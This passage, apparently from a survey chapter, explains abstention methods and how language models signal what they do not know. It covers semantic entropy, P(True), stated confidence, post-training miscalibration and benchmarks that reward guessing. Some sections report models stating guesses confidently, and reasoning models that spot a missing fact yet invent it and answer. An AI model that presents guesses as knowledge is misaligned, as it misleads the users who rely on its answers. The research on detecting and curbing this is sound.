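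Each weight is an input's probability in the new data divided by its probability in the old data. Cool days get a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and hot days get 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. The 80 cool days then have a total weight of 50, and 16 hot days add 40, so the developer needs an interval of 5 megawatts to reach 90%.

The full method also includes the new case and treats its unknown error as infinite. This matters little in the example above, where the new case has only about 2% of the total weight. But suppose only one held-out day was hot and every future day will be hot. The cool days then have no weight, and the hot day and the new case have half each. With half the weight on an infinite error, no finite interval can reach 90% coverage, so the method abstains.

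Lawal and colleagues estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. In new regimes, the method abstained on 85% of cases on average. It abstained as often with exact weights, so the cause was a shortage of relevant held-out cases rather than poor estimation. This caution was reasonable, but not every remaining answer was trustworthy. When predicting concrete strength, only 67% of the few intervals the method gave contained the true value. Reweighting also cannot detect a change in the relationship between inputs and answers, because it uses only the inputs.

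### Inputs that arrive one at a time

PQ learning starts from a batch of new inputs, but many systems must answer each input before the next one arrives. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) study a stream of T inputs in which some are ordinary draws from one distribution and an adversary inserts the rest. The learner is not told which are which. It is penalized for every wrong answer and for abstaining on an ordinary input, but not for abstaining on an inserted one.

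Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, first solve an easier version in which the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. The learner keeps a list of all the rules that fit the labels so far. For each new input it considers what would remain of the list under either answer. If a large and varied set of rules would survive both ways, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that leaves more. A mistake therefore removes a fixed share of the remaining uncertainty, which can happen only a limited number of times:

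mistakes ≤ d × ln(1 + T) ÷ ln(4/3)

With intervals and a million inputs, the learner makes at most 96 mistakes and, on average, abstains on at most two ordinary inputs. The adversary may insert any number of inputs.

When the learner does not know the distribution, the guarantees are much weaker. Yu and Blanchard's algorithm, AbstainBoost, can keep both mistakes and unnecessary abstentions to roughly T^(3/4) over T inputs, leaving aside constants, logarithms and the complexity of the class. Blanchard and colleagues reduce this to √T and prove that no method can do better in general. For a million inputs, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and √T is 1,000. A learner can make fewer mistakes than this only by abstaining more often on ordinary inputs.

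These results assume that one fixed rule from a known class determines every label, including those of the inserted inputs. For general classes, they also assume that the adversary chooses its inputs in advance. If the adversary can react to the learner's answers, the known guarantees hold only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers.

### Learning from an expert when to stop

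A robot or self-driving car faces a further complication, because each action affects what it encounters next. Goel and colleagues extend PQ learning to this case. Their learner has recordings of the situations an expert faced and the actions the expert took in the old environment, but only the situations from the new one. For example, a carmaker might have full steering data from its own vehicles and ordinary dashcam footage from another city.

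Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, keeps every policy that matches the expert's recorded actions, picks one to drive, and chooses a small group of the others as validators. The car continues as long as all the validators would take the same action and stops at the first disagreement.

A small group is enough because of symmetry. If one challenger and 19 validators are drawn at random from the same source, each of these 20 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the driving policy on any given journey. The challenger therefore disagrees before every validator at most 5% of the time. The algorithm chooses its source of validators so that a similar limit holds for any policy that matches the recordings, including the expert's own. As a result, the car usually stops before it departs from what the expert would have done.

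Running Rejectron separately at every step would also work, but the number of journeys required would grow with the square of the number of steps. SeqRejectron avoids this growth as long as the total penalty for a journey stays bounded. It guarantees that the car rarely stops in the old environment and that, in the new one, it does only slightly worse than the expert before it stops.

The basic version assumes that the same expert drives in both environments and that the class of policies includes the expert's policy. Goel and colleagues show that the guarantees weaken gradually if these assumptions are slightly wrong. A more practical limitation is that the guarantees don't cover what happens after the system stops. This is reasonable for a car that can pull over safely, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is itself dangerous.

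### Language models that choose from a list

Companies also use language models to choose from a fixed list, for example to send a customer's message to the right department. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, designed a system for such decisions that answers only if the predicted chance of error is below a threshold, and otherwise abstains. A small statistical model makes this prediction, mainly from the number of options and how the language model spreads its probability over them.

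To set the threshold, Saeed and colleagues divide labelled examples into two halves. They take candidate thresholds from the first half and test them on the second, from strictest to most lenient. A threshold passes if the 90% upper confidence bound on its error rate is below the target. They stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. The guarantee assumes that the examples and later cases from the same regime are exchangeable. Saeed and colleagues claim no guarantee for a new kind of shift, and report how often the error rate exceeded the target.

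They tested two small Qwen3 models under nine kinds of shift, with three training runs each. The changes included unfamiliar banking requests, different proportions of topics and reworded options. With a target error rate of 10%, the results were as follows:

| Method | Tests over the target, smaller model | Tests over the target, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability, with a tested threshold | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
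| Conformal sets, answering if one option remains | 14 of 27 | 9 of 27 |
| SHIFT-JEV | 4 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

SHIFT-JEV answered 33% of the shifted inputs with the smaller model and 60% with the larger one, and got about 5% and 6% of those wrong on average. With a target of 5%, it stayed within the limit in every test, but only by abstaining on nearly everything. On the banking requests and a set of financial news topics, even the most confident 5% of the smaller model's decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so no threshold could have let it answer many of these inputs while keeping errors within the limit.

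SHIFT-JEV also measures how far each input lies from the familiar data, but leaves this distance out of the risk score. Distance alone predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger. Adding it to the risk score made the system exceed its targets more often. Some of the unfamiliar requests were far from the training data but easy, while some general-knowledge questions looked familiar and still got confident wrong answers.

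## The signals a language model has about its own knowledge

When a language model picks a department for a customer's message, it gives each department on the list a probability, which can serve as a confidence score. Most people use language models to write free text, which has no such ready-made score. Researchers try to derive one from the probabilities of the words, the model's judgement of its own answer, the agreement between repeated answers, the model's stated confidence, and the activity inside the network.

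### The probability of a sentence

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these numbers:

P(sentence) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

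The probability a language model assigns to a sentence is the chance that the model will write exactly that sentence, which can differ greatly from the chance that the sentence is true. One reason is that probability falls with length. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole sentence has a probability of only about 12%, and an extra clause would lower it further even if the clause were true.

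The probability of a response also depends on its wording. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time and "The capital of France is Paris" the other 20%. The most likely wording has a probability of only 50%, although the model gives the same answer every time.

The usual correction for length is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, but the average can hide a single low-probability token. Suppose 19 tokens have a probability of 99% and one has 30%. Averaging the logarithms and converting back to a probability gives about 93%. That score is the same whether the 30% token is the year of a battle, in which case the date may well be wrong, or the first word of the answer, where the low probability only reflects a choice between "The" and "It".

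Adding up the probabilities of all sentences with the same meaning would remove the effect of wording, but the total would still be the probability that the model makes the claim, not the probability that the claim is true. A model learns from what people write, so it can assign a high probability to a misconception that many people repeat.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because the whole answer is one letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects when the prompt included the lettered options. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration dropped sharply, and the largest model chose that option too rarely. The letter probabilities, like an image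 classifier's softmax scores, only compare the listed options with each other.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues also had the model answer questions in its own words. They then showed it each question with its answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and measured the probability it gave to "(A)", which they called P(True).

Without examples in the prompt, the models' P(True) scores were poorly calibrated, with most near 50%. With 20 worked examples, the scores became reasonably well calibrated, mainly because they moved closer to the models' actual accuracy rather than because they better separated right answers from wrong ones. Showing a model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer programs. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were correct much more often than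 answers overall.

The models were better at judging smaller models' answers than their own. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers lie close to its boundary between plausible and implausible, since it would not have written an answer it rated implausible. P(True) is therefore least reliable on the errors that need flagging. It can catch a slip that looks wrong on a second reading, but a model that has learned something false will probably rely on it again when checking its answer.

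A related score, P(IK), for "I know," estimates the probability that the model knows the answer before it writes one. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model each trivia question 30 times and counted the right answers. They added a small output to the model and trained the whole network to predict the share of right answers from the question alone. On new trivia questions, the predictions were very well calibrated.

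P(IK) measures success, and a model can succeed without knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100. If it picked a number at random, it would be right about 75% of the time.

### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model has no basis for an answer, it may give a different one each time it is asked. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such answers confabulations, meaning wrong claims that depend on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to draw the tokens. When they asked Llama 2 Chat what the protein STARD10 does, one answer said it regulates a cell's internal skeleton, another said it regulates the exchange of genes between chromosomes, and a third said it regulates the breakdown of fats.

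Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings of such answers vary. The simplest version needs only the text of the answers:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, drawing tokens at random each time.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own. Compare each later answer with one member of every existing group, and use a language model to check whether each of the two implies the other.
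3. If both implications hold for some group, add the answer to it. Otherwise, start a new group.
4. Divide the size of each group by ten to estimate the probability p of that meaning.
5. Calculate the entropy, which is −p × ln(p) added up over the groups.

Suppose ten answers fall into three groups of 6, 3 and 1. The probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

semantic entropy = 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90 nats

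A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If all ten answers meant the same, the entropy would be 0, and if all ten differed in meaning, it would be 2.30. Entropy calculated from the exact wording would be 2.30 in either case if no two answers used the same words. The size of the largest group is a simpler score, but it doesn't reflect how the other answers are spread. Groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have the same 60% majority as the example but an entropy of 1.23.

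Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with six models from 2023, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They compared how well different signals ranked right answers above wrong ones:

| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wording | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the network's internal state | 0.687 |

P(True) improved with model size, so it may compare better on today's much larger models. In a newer study, Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, withholding the same share of answers with each signal. When they chose which answers to withhold by the average log-probability of the tokens, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 85% when they used semantic entropy.

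The groups depend on what counts as the same meaning. Asked when a television service was launched, Llama 2 Chat sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the two answers in different groups and raised a false alarm.

Longer texts need an extra step, because a model that writes a biography twice may cover different events each time. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims and had a language model write questions that each claim could answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and compared them with the original claim. This separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

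The method takes a lot of computation. Ten answers with ten different meanings require 45 comparisons, each in two directions. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the computation with a Bayesian estimate of the entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead trains a small classifier to predict from the network's internal state whether the semantic entropy would be high, so the model needs to answer only once.

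### Errors that the model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong date ten times out of ten, all the answers fall into one group with p = 1, and the semantic entropy is −1 × ln(1) = 0. Ten right answers would give the same score, so no threshold can separate the two cases. Sampling a hundred answers would not help, because they would all agree. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford statement (2024) that the method will not catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is both confident and systematic.

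The blind spot also limits the AUROC. Suppose a model repeats 30% of its errors every time, its other errors vary, and all its right answers are as consistent as the repeated errors. A ranking by consistency puts the varying errors below every right answer and ties the repeated errors with the right answers. The AUROC is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and better grouping or more samples could not raise it.

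Farquhar and colleagues counted all wrong answers in their tests, including those the model gives consistently, so 0.790 understates how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. But it is the right figure for silent failures, because a user who receives a wrong answer cannot tell whether the model would repeat it.

Disagreement between attempts can also make a model seem less reliable than it is. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason step by step through school arithmetic problems, different attempts often ended in different answers. The most common answer was still right almost every time, so the share of attempts that agreed with it was well below its accuracy. A model that abstained because of such disagreement would have withheld many right answers.

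### Confidence stated in words

The easiest signal for a user to obtain is the model's own statement of how sure it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested two forms of this statement on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The model gave either a percentage or one of seven expressions from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to equally spaced numbers from 0 to 1.

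The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For each question, the model had to rate each of the four options as though it were the model's own answer. Since only one option in four is right, a model that gave 100% confidence every time would have an expected calibration error of 0.75. The error for the smallest Gemma model's percentages was nearly as high, at 0.71. A user who relied on those percentages would have had almost no warning of a wrong answer.

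Part of the problem was that the models were more confident in an answer if it appeared to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, then measured the model's confidence in it. When the answer was in the model's turn, P(True) was on average 16 percentage points higher, stated percentages were 18 points higher, and the converted expressions were 27 points higher. The effect on stated percentages was 35 points in the larger Qwen model but less than 2 in the larger Llama model.

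Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that their models had no explicit way to tell their own words from someone else's. The chat format provides a way to do so by marking who wrote each turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore proposed moving the model's answer into the user's turn before asking how confident the model is in it. This improved calibration without retraining.

It is less clear whether this helps to find errors. Three quarters of the rated options were wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in all of them will reduce the calibration error, even if it leaves their ranking unchanged. In ordinary conversation, the change could also add a different bias. Models sometimes adjust their confidence to agree with the user, so they may rate an answer too highly if the user seems to believe it.

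### What post-training does to calibration

Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant through post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 is an early and widely cited source for the finding that post-training harms calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a general pattern in which base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training worsens their calibration even when it improves their accuracy.

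Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the effect in June 2026. They tested each model before and after post-training, and tested the post-trained version both with a plain prompt and in the chat format that users see. The figures below are expected calibration errors on MMLU, averaged over the six models:

| Source of the confidence | Base model | After post-training, plain prompt | After post-training, chat format |
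|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Percentage stated by the model | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Expression chosen by the model | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Figures can be compared within a row, but the first row cannot be compared with the lower three, because those include ratings of options that the model would not have chosen. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their probabilities, so one cannot tell from the table which of the two a user should prefer.

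The models behind these averages differed widely. In the chat format, the larger Llama model was right on 79% of the questions and had a calibration error of 0.11 for its answer letters. The smallest Gemma model was right on 58% and had an error of 0.42, about what it would get by giving 100% confidence to every letter it chose.

These results cover open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The comparison requires both the base and post-trained versions of a model, so it leaves out commercial systems whose developers do not release the base version. The figures may not apply to the strongest current models, which are much larger and have had different post-training.

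Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration depends on the type of post-training. They compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model: the base model, a version fine-tuned to imitate example answers, and a version also trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Only the third was badly miscalibrated. The first two were trained with cross-entropy loss, while the third was trained to favour preferred answers.

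Other researchers cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offer more specific explanations. Leng and colleagues found that the reward models that score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are right. Xiao and colleagues blame language models' tendency to concentrate probability on one preferred answer at the expense of others that may be correct. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

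Kadavath and colleagues found that a simple fix, temperature scaling with T = 2.5, largely restored the calibration of their post-trained models on three tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that temperature scaling could not correct. Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration if the reward is designed to do so. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) bases the reward on the model's token-level confidence and reports better calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions with no loss of accuracy.

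Post-training can also make a model's confidence signals worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues trained three models with a reward for correct answers, which raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points. In the two Qwen models, most changes in AUROC, which measures this ranking, were modest. In the Llama model, token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy often became much worse at ranking answers. A classifier that read the model's internal state held up better, provided the researchers refitted it after the training.

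### Features for known and unknown names

A classifier of this kind is called a probe. Like the small network in Rabanser and Papernot's test for ranking error, it learns to predict wrong answers from the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers inside the model. Unlike semantic entropy, a probe can detect errors that the model repeats every time, as long as its training examples include such errors. But a probe alone does not show what the numbers represent.

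In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an explanation using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as the sum of a few directions from a very large collection. Each direction, or feature, often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone.

The researchers asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They measured how often each feature was active on known and unknown names. A feature that responded to 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would have a separation score of 0.85. They selected the features with the highest minimum score across the four categories, so a feature that worked only for films would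 not qualify.

Researchers found one feature in the model's middle layers that responds mostly to known names and another that responds mostly to unknown ones. The "unknown" feature was active for an invented player called Wilson Brown, a film called *20 Angry Men* and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". It was also active more often for songs released after the model's training data ended.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed the hidden state while the post-trained model was reading a question:

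new state = old state + α × feature direction

Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly. The unaltered model declined to answer when asked about Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer with the "known" direction added.

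These additions were about twice as large as the hidden state, so they show what the features can do at high strength rather than how much they matter in normal use. A second experiment is better evidence of their normal role. The researchers changed the model's weights so that no part of it could write in the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and a Llama model.

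The features seem to work partly by controlling how the model retrieves facts. Components called attention heads copy information about a name to the position where the model produces its answer. The "unknown" feature makes these heads attend less to the name. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, but the same features also influenced refusals in the post-trained model. This suggests that post-training taught the model to use an existing signal, which would explain how a model could have information about gaps in its knowledge before it was trained to report them.

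A model can recognise a name without knowing the requested fact. A player counts as known if the model can give two facts about him, yet it may be wrong about a third. If the "known" feature encourages an answer in such cases, the model could answer an obscure question about a famous person wrongly and without warning. Ferrando and colleagues found other features that predicted wrong answers, and they caution that a model that recognises names may lack other kinds of self-knowledge.

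### New subjects and formats

P(IK) gives the clearest picture of how a fitted signal transfers. Kadavath and colleagues trained one version on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming, then tested both on all four subjects and on school maths problems. The table gives the AUROC for the model with 52 billion parameters:

| Test subject | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four subjects |
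|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems, new to both | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The version trained only on trivia did better than chance on every subject, but the gaps in the table show how far it fell short. Its calibration transferred less well than its ranking. On story completion, for instance, it gave uniformly low scores. On the school maths problems it was mostly underconfident, while the version trained on more subjects was overconfident. An operator who kept the trivia threshold would therefore withhold too many maths answers with the first version and too few with the second.

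The probe that Farquhar and colleagues trained also got worse when its training questions came from a different collection than its test questions. They compared the probe with semantic entropy, which needs no training examples and had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes they tested. An operator still has to choose a threshold for semantic entropy, and a suitable one may differ between subjects.

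Changes in format, such as a "none of the above" option or longer answers, can matter as much as changes in subject. A signal that works on short trivia questions therefore needs retesting before anyone relies on it for reports or code.

### Self-knowledge or familiarity

Some researchers think this evidence shows that language models have more self-knowledge than they express. Farquhar and colleagues argue that models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier work suggested, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know". The gap between models' overconfident statements and their informative internal states supports this view, as do the features that post-training seems to reuse.

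Nakkiran and colleagues trained small additions to base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own answers. The models that learned to do this accurately were also better calibrated. The prediction is about what the model will say and requires no knowledge of the right answer, so it is closer to self-knowledge than a probe for correctness is.

Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, assume that models can already judge their own limits and try to strengthen that ability. They have a model invent tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible, judge each task eight times, and earn a reward for agreeing with itself. On a test of whether a model's later judgements matched its earlier ones, Llama's score rose from 33.6% to 43.0%, which they report as a 28% gain relative to the starting score. However, a model could earn the full reward by being consistently wrong.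 Scores on an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions also rose by six or seven points, but a model can recognise many unanswerable questions by their type without knowing anything about the gaps in its own knowledge.

The signals may instead reflect how familiar or difficult a question is for models in general, rather than what the particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues raise this possibility about P(IK). They found that P(IK) rises when the prompt includes a document containing the answer, but such a document would make the question easier for any model, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

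Good discrimination is not proof of self-knowledge either. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Both answer the same 50 correctly, each answers 20 that the other gets wrong, and both miss the remaining 10. A score based only on difficulty would rank the 50 highest, the 10 lowest and the other 40 equally in between. For either model, that score has an AUROC of 0.90, although it does not separate the 20 middle questions the model gets right from the 20 it gets wrong. The 0.864 that P(IK) achieved on trivia could therefore come from difficulty alone.

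Kadavath and colleagues ran a more direct test with two models of roughly equal ability that had learned from different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. Training each model's P(IK) on the other's record of right and wrong answers had a small effect in the direction expected if models have self-knowledge. This is modest evidence, from models that are now old, that part of the signal is specific to the model. Much of the rest may reflect how hard the question is, which is still useful for deciding what to withhold.

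The difference between measuring a question's difficulty and measuring the model's own knowledge matters most when a model has an unusual gap, such as a common subject missing from its training data. A score based on difficulty would rate questions on that subject as easy and fail to flag the model's errors. Developers can check for this by training a second probe on another model's record of right and wrong answers. If it predicts their own model's errors as well as the first probe does, the signal reflects the difficulty of the questions rather than what the model knows.

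## Scoring and training language models to say they do not know

A language model can answer a question even when it carries a usable signal that it does not know the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. A user could tell from the disagreement that the model was guessing, but only by asking more than once, because each answer was a precise date with no sign of doubt.

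Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to how models learn to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. Their analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. This explains where the false dates come from, but not why a model still states them after post-training instead of admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues blame that on how developers grade models.

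### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is the better choice however small p is.

Suppose two models take a 1,000-question test that awards one point for each correct answer and nothing otherwise. Both can answer 700 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One responds "I don't know" to the remaining 300, so it scores 700 and makes no errors. The other guesses, scoring about 730 and making about 270 errors. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring version will keep the one that guesses.

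Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades responses from 1 to 10, but under its rubric "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response that contains invented facts.

### A penalty that sets a confidence threshold

Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers. The developer chooses a threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t). The expected score of an answer is then

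p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when this expected score is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t, and p × t cancels from both sides to leave p > t. The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. This is Chow's rule applied to an exam, with a referral cost of 1 − t.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. Other combinations work out as follows:

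| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some exams for people have used penalties for wrong answers, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. In addition to such penalties, Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the threshold, because otherwise developers have to guess how cautious the grader wants the model to be, and no single model can suit every grader. They also want the penalties added to the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a few specialist hallucination tests would not outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing.

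Stating the threshold also lets a tester ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model answers fewer of them, but more accurately, as the threshold t rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. It doesn't require the model to state its confidence as a number.

### Objections to the grading argument

Developers use right-or-wrong scores as rewards in reinforcement learning as well as in benchmarks, so this scoring can affect how a model behaves. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a version from each stage of post-training. Abstention on unanswerable questions improved in most respects while the model learned from example answers and human preferences, then got worse after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

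Zhang and colleagues tested the incentive more directly by training Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a varying reward for abstaining. The trained models answered nearly every question when abstaining also earned −1, but far fewer when it earned −0.9. Treating "I don't know" as an error therefore seems to suppress it.

The same experiment casts doubt on whether a penalty can set the threshold precisely. With a reward of r for abstaining, answering has the higher expected reward when p exceeds (1 + r) ÷ 2. The threshold is therefore 5% at r = −0.9, 25% at r = −0.5 and 50% at r = 0, so the share of questions answered should fall gradually as r rises. Instead, it dropped sharply at r = −0.9 and barely changed at higher values. The models responded to whether abstaining was better than being wrong, but hardly at all to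 the size of the difference. This evidence concerns penalties during training, and a large model may follow a penalty more closely when it is stated in the instructions.

A penalty for wrong answers also gives a model a reason to abstain, but it does not help the model recognize which answers are wrong. If a model is 95% confident in a popular misconception, it will answer even at a confidence threshold of t = 0.9. Better grading can remove errors the model is unsure about, but not errors it would repeat every time.

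Kalai and colleagues concede that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. Ideally a penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does, but that depends on the user and the task. They also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" leave out much of what a good response can do, such as hedging, omitting a doubtful detail or asking what the user meant. A biography with one false date is better than one with ten, though both contain errors. They argue that web search will not solve the problem, because a search sometimes finds nothing, and right-or-wrong grading then still rewards a guess.

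### Questions that have no definite answer

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 sets of questions, over 35,000 of which have no definite answer. It also includes answerable ones, so a model that always declined would not look good on every measure. Kirichenko and colleagues sort the unanswerable questions into six kinds, shown here with invented examples:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | What was the first joke ever told? |
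| The question assumes something false | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| The answer may have changed since training | Who won the most recent World Cup? |
| The answer depends on personal opinion | Is it better to live in a city or a village? |
| The accompanying text lacks a necessary fact | How many apples are left, if the story never says how many there were? |
| The user's meaning is unclear | When is the next match? |

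Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable versions of existing school arithmetic and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Saying "I don't know" or pointing out what is missing counts as abstaining. A second language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

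Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases. Model size made little difference, with almost the same average recall for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, even on mathematics and science. When one of them was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

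The reasoning often expressed doubt that did not appear in the final answer. In some cases the model identified a missing number, made one up and solved the resulting problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models recognize internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. Giving the judge the reasoning as well as the answer would flag more of these cases, but it also produced more false alarms. An instruction describing when to abstain worked better, improving recall with little increase in needless abstention.

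Newer models have replaced all the ones in this study, including GPT-4o and o1, so its figures do not show how current systems perform. The direct comparison also covers only two reasoning models, and varying the amount of reasoning in o1 gave mixed results. The benchmark is a limited test of self-knowledge because most of its questions would be unanswerable for anyone, so it reveals little about the gaps in a particular model's knowledge.

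### Questions that have answers the model may not know

*AA-Omniscience* tests those gaps. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built it from 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Every question has one short answer, and the models may not use search or other tools. The instructions say to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define two measures:

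index = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

The index deducts one point for an error, which corresponds to t = 0.5. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of answers that are wrong, which is usually much lower.

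In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored exactly 0 and ranked fourth. Scores have risen considerably since then. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a score of 13 soon after the launch, and in mid-September 2026 Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44. In October, a revised question set dropped the questions that had become too easy. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page in early November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

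The table shows how differently models reach their scores. Figures marked with an asterisk are approximate and calculated from the other two in the row.

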